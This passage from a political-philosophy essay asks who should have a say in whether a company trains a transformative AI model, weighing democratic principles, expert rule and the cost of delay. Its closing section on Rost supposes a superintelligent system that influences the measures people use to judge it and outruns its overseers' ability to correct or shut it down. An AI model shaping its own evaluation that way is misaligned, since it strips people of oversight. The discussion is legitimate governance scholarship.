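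Fung and Gray open with a case from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021), in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Some places get a milder climate and others get worse storms. Fung and Gray point out that even if the American public fully supported him, people harmed abroad would have no democratic way to object. In the novel, one country sends soldiers. It is hard to see what prior right the billionaire could have to set the world's temperature, or what right a company could have to run a risk of human extinction.

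Experts disagree about how dangerous such a model would be, and the company is the first to estimate the danger. If its estimate is final, the company decides for itself whether it needs anyone's approval, so somebody else has to make that judgement.

The other difficulty is that a right not to be endangered suggests a veto for each person, which medieval lawyers called approval as individuals, and not just a vote, because a majority cannot normally sign away one person's right to life. But nobody could run an airline if everyone had a veto, because aircraft occasionally crash on people who never agreed to the risk. Defenders of the reply still need to say how much risk a company may impose without asking, and when a majority's approval is enough, because prior rights alone do not settle either question.

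### Being bound instead of being affected

The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone bound by a decision's rules, and to no one else. People can be affected by a decision without being bound by it. In Goodin's example, a government's fishing quota binds only its own fishermen but also affects the catch of foreign fishermen.

If "all" means everyone a decision binds, the public has no claim to a say in a company's decision to train an AI model, because the company isn't giving the public orders or threatening penalties. The public gets its say through the government, whose laws permit or forbid the training. Foreigners have no say unless those laws bind them. If the finished model later gave its owner the power to rule other people, they would become subjects too late to take part in the decision that made this possible.

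The principle excludes foreigners less clearly than it seems to. Valentini, an Italian who lives in Germany, points out that American law already forbids her to steal on American territory and threatens to punish her if she does. In that sense, American law binds everyone on earth, however unlikely they are to go there.

Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, reaches a similarly wide electorate by a different argument:

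1. Coercion always invades a person's autonomy, because it subjects one person to another's will. This is true even of a slave whose master allows plenty of choice.
2. A democratic state must therefore justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, and must let them take part in the decision as free equals. A wise autocrat's just laws would fail this test.
3. Border controls coerce foreigners, through fences, detention and deportation.
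4. Foreigners must therefore have a part in deciding border policy, or in deciding to leave it to each state.

Abizadeh thinks this also dissolves Whelan's problem, which arises only if "the people" must exist as a fixed group before politics begins. If legitimacy instead requires justification to everyone subject to the power in question, the electorate has no boundary in principle.

The coercion rule has an odd result for AI. Training a model coerces no one, but a ban on training does if governments enforce it with sanctions against companies abroad. Foreigners would then have a claim to a say in the ban, but not in the training that made people want the ban. Valentini asks why coercion should matter so much more than other effects, when losing most of one's options can also damage autonomy. Abizadeh can accept this objection, since he does not reject the all-affected principle and says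 only that his argument about borders does not need it. His argument is good evidence that democracies can owe foreigners a say, but much weaker evidence that they owe one only to people they coerce.

### Power in proportion to stakes

Dahl noticed that the all-affected principle seems to favour unequal votes, since some people are more affected than others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey welcome this in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), arguing that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes. A person's stake is how much the options differ in their effect on that person's flourishing, not how strongly they feel about them. In national elections most citizens have roughly similar stakes, so equal votes are a reasonable approximation.

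They support the rule with a small theorem. Let I(x) measure how a person's interests fare under option x. Let f be a concave function, so that a given gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. In a choice between x and y, each person's vote has this weight:

|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

If people vote according to their interests, the option with the most weighted votes also has the highest total f(I) across the population. The votes for x add up to what people would gain from x instead of y, and the votes for y add up to what people would lose, so x wins when the gains are larger than the losses.

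Suppose a new model would benefit six people by one unit each and harm four others by three units each, after applying f. The model would be approved six to four under equal votes but rejected twelve to six under weighted votes.

The rule applies to private firms, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey count the capitalist firm among the main places where people have too little power. They doubt that the freedom to leave makes up for this, because quitting a job is often costly. Bystanders to AI development are worse off than employees because they don't even have the option of quitting. The rule gives experts no extra votes, so they must persuade everyone else.

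The weight of each person's vote on the company's model would depend on what the model might do. If it could kill everyone, people everywhere have roughly equal stakes, and the rule comes close to one person, one vote for the whole world. If it would only replace translators, translators should have more voting power than other people. The theorem assumes that someone can compare the stakes, but people disagree about AI largely because they expect different outcomes.

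*The All Affected Principle*, by Angell and Huseby, discusses an alternative from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca that avoids measuring stakes. Everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among decisions as they like. Someone who thinks AI is the most important issue of the century could use all of theirs on decisions about AI. But this gives more influence to people who feel strongly, even when strong feeling is a poor guide to who will be harmed.

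### One decision under each rule

The rules differ on who should have a say when a company in one country decides whether to train a much more capable model.

| Who gets a say? | Citizens of that country | Foreigners | Children | Future people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone possibly affected | Yes | Yes | Yes, but someone must act for the youngest | Disputed |
| Everyone affected, within prior rights | If the model seriously endangers them | On the same terms as citizens | On the same terms, through someone else | Disputed |
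| Everyone bound | Through the government that regulates the company | Only if its laws bind them | The law binds them, but others must act for the youngest | Not yet, as no law binds them |
| Everyone coerced | Over the state's coercion, not the training | Over coercion used on them | As for adults, through someone else | Not yet, as nobody coerces them |
| In proportion to stakes | According to stake | According to stake | Through trustees, and increasingly for themselves | Through present voters |

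The most obvious practical obstacle is giving foreigners a vote. Valentini thinks that letting everyone affected vote in an American presidential election would be disastrous in a world of separate states, and that the United States does not wrong her by withholding a vote it cannot give. Brighouse and Fleurbaey conclude nearly the opposite, that the world needs some kind of government because so many issues now have worldwide consequences. Between these positions, Fung and Gray mention a right to speak in a council and a duty on decision-makers to review how they affect others. A global citizens' assembly would also give foreigners a part without a world election.

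Children are already alive and may live with the results longest. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give them power as they become competent and assign the rest of their share to trustees. For major political questions, they would spread the children's share equally over all voters, so that parents don't get extra votes, and they prefer the same solution for future generations. But giving every voter the same extra weight leaves their relative power unchanged, so the result changes only if adults choose to vote with children in mind. A separate trustee with its own votes would protect children better.

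Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that we cannot affect people who live several generations from now, so leaving them out of a decision does not violate the principle. Philosophers often defend this kind of claim by pointing out that large decisions change who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. Without the decision, the people who live in 2200 would never have existed, so it did not make them worse off. If Tännsjö is right, the principle is defensible but much less useful, because it gives no grounds for objecting to a decision that leaves everyone in 2200 with a miserable life.

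### Applying the rules to AI governance

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political theorists at Stockholm University, have written more than most on who should govern AI worldwide. In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they start from the all-affected idea that, because AI affects everyone, its development and deployment should arguably be under democratic control. They argue that who should have a say depends on why we value democracy and what reasons there are to extend it to AI, rather than inferring that everyone should vote on it. That seems right, and it helps explain why the rules disagree. Someone who values democracy because it protects people's interests will look at who is affected, while someone who values it because it justifies coercion will look at who is coerced.

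In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), Erman and Furendal also argue that judging AI governance only by its results overlooks procedure, and with it legitimacy. *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* applies the point to companies. It accepts that companies can strengthen accountability and transparency, but argues that they currently lack the right kind of authority to make global governance democratic. On this view, a company would not gain the right to train its next model by consulting the whole world about it.

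Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue more directly from affectedness in *The Right to AI*. They write that AI already influences who gets a loan or a university place, and that decisions that affect the public should include the people affected. They also argue that the public should share control because it produced the material that companies use to train models. This second argument is based on contribution, so it could give a say to a writer whose books were used to train a model that never affected her.

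Their proposals for the near term include local AI councils that begin as advisers and may later gain the power to make decisions. Ideally, they would have citizens control the goals and limits of AI systems while specialists handle technical details in fields such as aviation. One of their nine case studies is WeBuildAI, in which donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations designed an algorithm for distributing donations. In tests on past data, the algorithm sent more donations to organisations serving poor areas with little access to food than the earlier human-run method had. The organisers could identify the main groups affected and bring them together. A company training a much more capable model would have to find a way to include several billion people, most of them outside the reach of any local council.

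## Which principles compete with approval by all?

If approval by all means that each person must agree, almost no proposal would pass. Suppose 1,000 people each have an independent 99% chance of approving a proposal. The chance that they all approve is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. With billions of people it is practically zero, however good the proposal. A unanimity rule therefore favours the status quo, which for transformative AI means not building it. Medieval lawyers avoided this problem in corporate bodies by letting a majority bind the rest.

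### When anyone can go ahead alone

The opposite rule, that any developer may act without asking, also goes wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why. Suppose ten developers could each launch a project that would do more harm than good. Each studies it honestly and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If p is that chance and N the number of developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

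1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

The most optimistic developer in effect decides for everyone, even if no developer is greedy or reckless. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them is badly wrong.

A veto produces the opposite error, because the most pessimistic person decides. Bostrom and colleagues mention the Norse myth in which the god Baldr could leave the underworld if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed. To compare the two errors, suppose each of the ten developers also has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a beneficial project.

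| Developers who must approve | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial project is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 65% | Almost zero |
| Any two | 26% | Almost zero |
| Six of the ten | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| All ten | Almost zero | 65% |

The curse is therefore a good reason to stop developers from acting alone, but not to give everyone a veto. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that developers defer to existing laws or hold a majority vote. Even letting the tallest person decide would work fairly well, because height has nothing to do with optimism.

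Bostrom and colleagues also discuss who should vote. A vote among those able to launch the project would leave out anyone who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. In AI, a vote among the leading companies would exclude researchers who avoided those companies for that reason. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving everyone affected a vote, but leave the question open.

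The 65% figure is not an estimate for AI. AI companies read the same research and hire each other's staff, so their mistakes probably overlap. That makes ten companies less dangerous than ten independent guessers, but it also makes a vote among them less useful. Commercial pressure adds a bias the model leaves out, since each company has a financial reason to believe its product is safe.

### Elected governments

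The most obvious alternative to asking everyone is to let elected governments decide. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that broad participation takes time and money, can lead to worse decisions and overlaps with existing institutions. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* also favours indirect oversight, partly because participation places a heavy burden on citizens.

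Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, describe the main step in Himmelreich's argument. He holds that participation is worth its burdens when something coerces people, has pervasive effects on their lives or draws them into a shared system of cooperation. Himmelreich thinks AI does none of these things by itself. A court that uses an algorithm, for example, was already coercive without it. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that hospitals, banks and courts now depend on AI so heavily that nobody can opt out, which they count as a kind of coercion.

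That stretches the word, but they don't need it. Pervasive effects are enough on Himmelreich's own account, and transformative AI has them by definition. His argument is therefore much stronger for a hospital's scheduling software than for superintelligence. Still, the reply shows only that such AI needs democratic authorisation, which a parliament could give. Maas and Moreno Inglés themselves want representative groups to take part instead of everybody, provided these groups can refuse a system altogether.

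Elected governments have advantages over the assemblies and consultations that reformers propose. They already exist, they can enforce what they decide, and voters can remove them. But they are slow, and they have no authority beyond their borders. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, if every developer defers to national law, the most optimistic country will allow the project, so the unilateralist's curse recurs among states.

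Dario Amodei has raised both problems. In a February 2026 podcast interview, he cited the slowness of legislatures as a reason to be careful about regulating AI through legislation at all, as well as a reason to keep them out of writing Claude's constitution for now. In September, CBS asked whether he would give up the technology to the government. "To the right combination of governments," he answered, because a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He then said he did not know about "handing over" and spoke of joint oversight instead. Lovely asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who built the first nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say in their use.

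Amodei is right to fear a single government, and that is a good reason to involve several. His argument that legislatures are too slow is weaker. If lawmakers need two years to decide, companies could wait two years. Amodei can reply that a company that waits alone will fall behind, but he has also called for the industry to be able to slow down deliberately. The slowness of legislatures is therefore at least as good a reason to slow AI as to keep legislatures out.

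Frazier, in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), adds that so many Americans distrust Congress that they would reject whatever values it chose for AI. He proposes a council of 100 randomly selected citizens who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. The council would choose three AI constitutions, and companies would have to train models on one of them to win federal contracts. This would give companies a financial reason to follow the council's choice, but they could still decline the contracts, and the council would have no say in whether anyone builds more powerful models.

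### Experts

The case for letting experts decide starts from democracy's weaknesses. An essay published by Publix, a German journalism centre, defends democratic control of AI but concedes that voters can be slow, change course on a whim and ignore technical knowledge. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that voters' incompetence justifies restricting political participation.

Central banks are the best example of expert rule that works. Politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy in the short term even when this causes inflation, so many democracies let independent economists set interest rates. Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that legislatures keep some control because they can see whether the bank meets its inflation target, question its leaders and replace them. An AI regulator could work similarly, with a legislature deciding how much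 risk is acceptable and experts judging whether a model stays within that limit.

The comparison fails if experts also choose the goal. Whether a 5% risk of catastrophe is worth a cure for cancer depends on how people value safety, health and the future, and training in computer science doesn't help much with that. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge. Samuel's reply about public ignorance also applies here, namely that people can judge the broad choice without the technical details. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI also work for the companies that want to build it.

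### What people want from a decision

Two studies of other subjects give some evidence of whom people trust to decide and why they want a say.

*SETI and Democracy* (2020) asked how humanity should decide on its reply to a message from extraterrestrials. An international protocol from 1989 calls for "appropriate international consultations" before any reply but does not define them. For the paper, the polling company Survation asked 2,000 British adults in September 2019 who should determine the response.

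| Who should decide? | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| A team of scientists | 39% |
| Elected representatives | 15% |
| A planet-wide referendum | 11% |
| A citizens' assembly | 11% |
| Don't know | 23% |

Few people wanted everyone to vote, even on a question that would affect all of humanity. But the three democratic methods together got 37%, almost as much support as the scientists. The poll also made people choose one method, while people the researchers asked in person usually wanted a mixture.

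The survey is weak evidence about AI. It covered one country during the Brexit crisis, when many people were unhappy with both referendums and politicians. The astronomers who received a message would also have nothing to sell, unlike an AI company's scientists. The survey does show that a public might choose to leave a decision to experts. Experts chosen this way would have a form of approval that self-appointed experts lack.

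*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, Max Planck Institute, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment on whether people value having a say for itself or for its results. Students earned money for a tedious task and were supposed to pay a 30% tax, which went to one of ten organisations chosen at random. They could give up some of their earnings to have the money allocated by vote instead. In one version the most popular organisation received everything, in another the three most popular shared the money, and in a third each organisation's share grew with its votes.

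Students paid more for a system that gave them more influence, and they were also more willing to pay the tax under it. Most of them believed, correctly, that other students would vote for organisations they themselves found acceptable. Engel concludes that they were paying mainly to send the money where they wanted it to go, rather than to take part.

If people feel the same way about AI, they might accept a decision by experts or officials they expect to produce good results. But the students knew all ten organisations in advance, whereas nobody can inspect the results of superintelligence before someone builds it. When people can't check the outcome, a vote may be their only protection. The experiment also measured what people want, which doesn't settle what they have a right to.

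### Freedom to innovate

On another view, developers need no permission from governments, experts or the public unless someone shows that their product will cause harm. Being affected by a decision does not, on this view, entitle a person to a say in it. In Nozick's example, a woman's choice of husband affects the suitors she rejects, but they have no right to a vote on whom she marries.

The best case for this rule comes from history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that their own advice might have done more harm than good in the past. Much progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Bostrom and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the American war in Vietnam. If he had imagined a vote among everyone with access to the documents, he would probably have kept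 quiet.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. Societies also used to punish independent thinking severely, which may have more than cancelled out the unilateralist's curse. Modern science rewards originality, so that protection may no longer exist.

A better reply is that freedom to innovate works when people can correct mistakes. If a new app turns out to be harmful, its maker can withdraw it. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, expecting them to do little harm, and nobody has been able to eradicate them. The first clear proof that a superintelligence is harmful might be a catastrophe. The rule is a sensible default for most AI products, but for a system that could do irreversible damage, it makes more sense to ask the developer to show that it is safe.

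### The cost of delay

Waiting for approval has drawbacks, as does waiting for proof of safety. Nick Bostrom, who helped to describe the unilateralist's curse, argues in detail against long delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

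In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone. Launching it now increases life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

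Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate afterwards and r the speed at which research reduces the risk. His formula implies that people should stop waiting once the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

By this standard, humanity would accept about a 19% chance of extinction if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. At that point, another year of research would save about 2% of people, but about 2% who would have survived the launch would die during that year. If the risk started at 50%, the wait would be about nine years.

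Bostrom's more complex models account for people's dislike of gambling with their lives and for faster safety progress once researchers have the finished system to study. In these models, the best course is often to move quickly until the system exists, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. He also warns that a pause can backfire, for example by moving the work to military programmes or less careful countries, or by becoming permanent.

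These models count only people who are already alive, so they treat extinction as no worse than the deaths of everyone now living. Bostrom wrote, in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, that he would not argue for this stance as the correct one. He also says that the paper does not by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

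Bostrom's argument counts strongly against giving everyone a veto. A healthy 25-year-old who refuses to approve superintelligence might deprive a dying person of a cure. Bostrom accepts that their interests conflict, because the old, the sick and the poor generally gain more from an early launch, while people who are young and comfortable have less reason to hurry.

But Bostrom's own analogy to surgery makes it hard to leave the decision to a company. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, even when the operation is clearly a good idea. Superintelligence would affect everyone at once, including the people who refused it. Since this makes individual consent impossible, some fair procedure has to decide between those who want it and those who don't. Bostrom's numbers are relevant to that procedure, but they don't entitle a company to skip it.

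### Rights against the majority

A majority can also abuse its power. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, criticises what he calls "homogenizing democracy", in which a majority decides what the good life is and pushes everyone else to go along. Liberal societies don't allow this. Christians, for example, may not force others to go to church, however many Christians there are. If a majority could use superintelligence to enforce its values, minorities would find it very hard to escape.

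In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, Dickens (2026) therefore favors giving many people their own AI over having one superintelligence that obeys the voters. Developers would release each improved model to everyone and keep each improvement small, so that no one with the newest model could defeat everyone else. Dickens gives this plan at most a 10% chance of preventing a developer from keeping the best AI for itself. It would also need a binding international agreement to keep progress slow, so even this plan for protecting individuals depends on a collective decision.

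Dickens would rather pause AI development and wishes people could vote on whether companies may build unsafe superintelligence. This is consistent with his worry about majorities, because a vote could decide whether anyone may build such a system, while rights would limit what its owners or a majority could do with it.

Rights alone cannot easily settle whether to build transformative AI. A researcher can appeal to freedom of inquiry and a neighbour to a right not to be endangered, so someone still has to decide which right prevails. Rights also protect only those who have them. Dickens points out that liberal societies have done little for farm animals and might do no better for digital minds.

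### When people can no longer judge

All these ways of deciding assume that people can tell roughly how well the decision-maker is doing. Rost argues that political theory has always taken this for granted, because rulers and ruled have always had similar minds. He calls this "cognitive comparability" and asks what would happen if a superintelligent system had authority over some area of government, even if its power were limited and people had a legal right to shut it down.

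If a central bank explains itself badly, a legislature can still question or replace its leaders, so one check can make up for another. Rost argues that with superintelligence the checks would fail together. People must understand the system's reasons to accept them, assess its performance to hold it to account, and recognise abuse to contest it. Overseers may be unable to do any of this if the system is far more capable than they are.

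Rost distinguishes between reasoning that people cannot see and reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools might solve the first problem, but the second would remain, and he thinks it needs new political theory.

One objection is that people often judge results without understanding how someone achieved them, as patients do with doctors. Rost answers that a superintelligent system could influence the measures people use to judge it, and might be the only one able to tell whether those measures still reflect what people care about. That is a serious problem for broad goals such as a fair economy, but less so for narrow tasks with results that people can easily check, such as whether a treaty partner has dismantled a missile.

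Rost also assumes a single system. Several systems with different goals might expose one another's mistakes, although people would still have to decide which one to believe. He therefore has not shown that a superintelligence could never govern legitimately, but he gives good reason to doubt that a legal right to switch it off would be enough.

His argument is about AI that governs, and a company that trains a model has not yet put it in charge of anything. But his argument makes the timing of approval much more important. Voters can usually correct a bad decision at the next election, but if they approve superintelligence and later lose the ability to judge or restrain it, they can't withdraw their approval.
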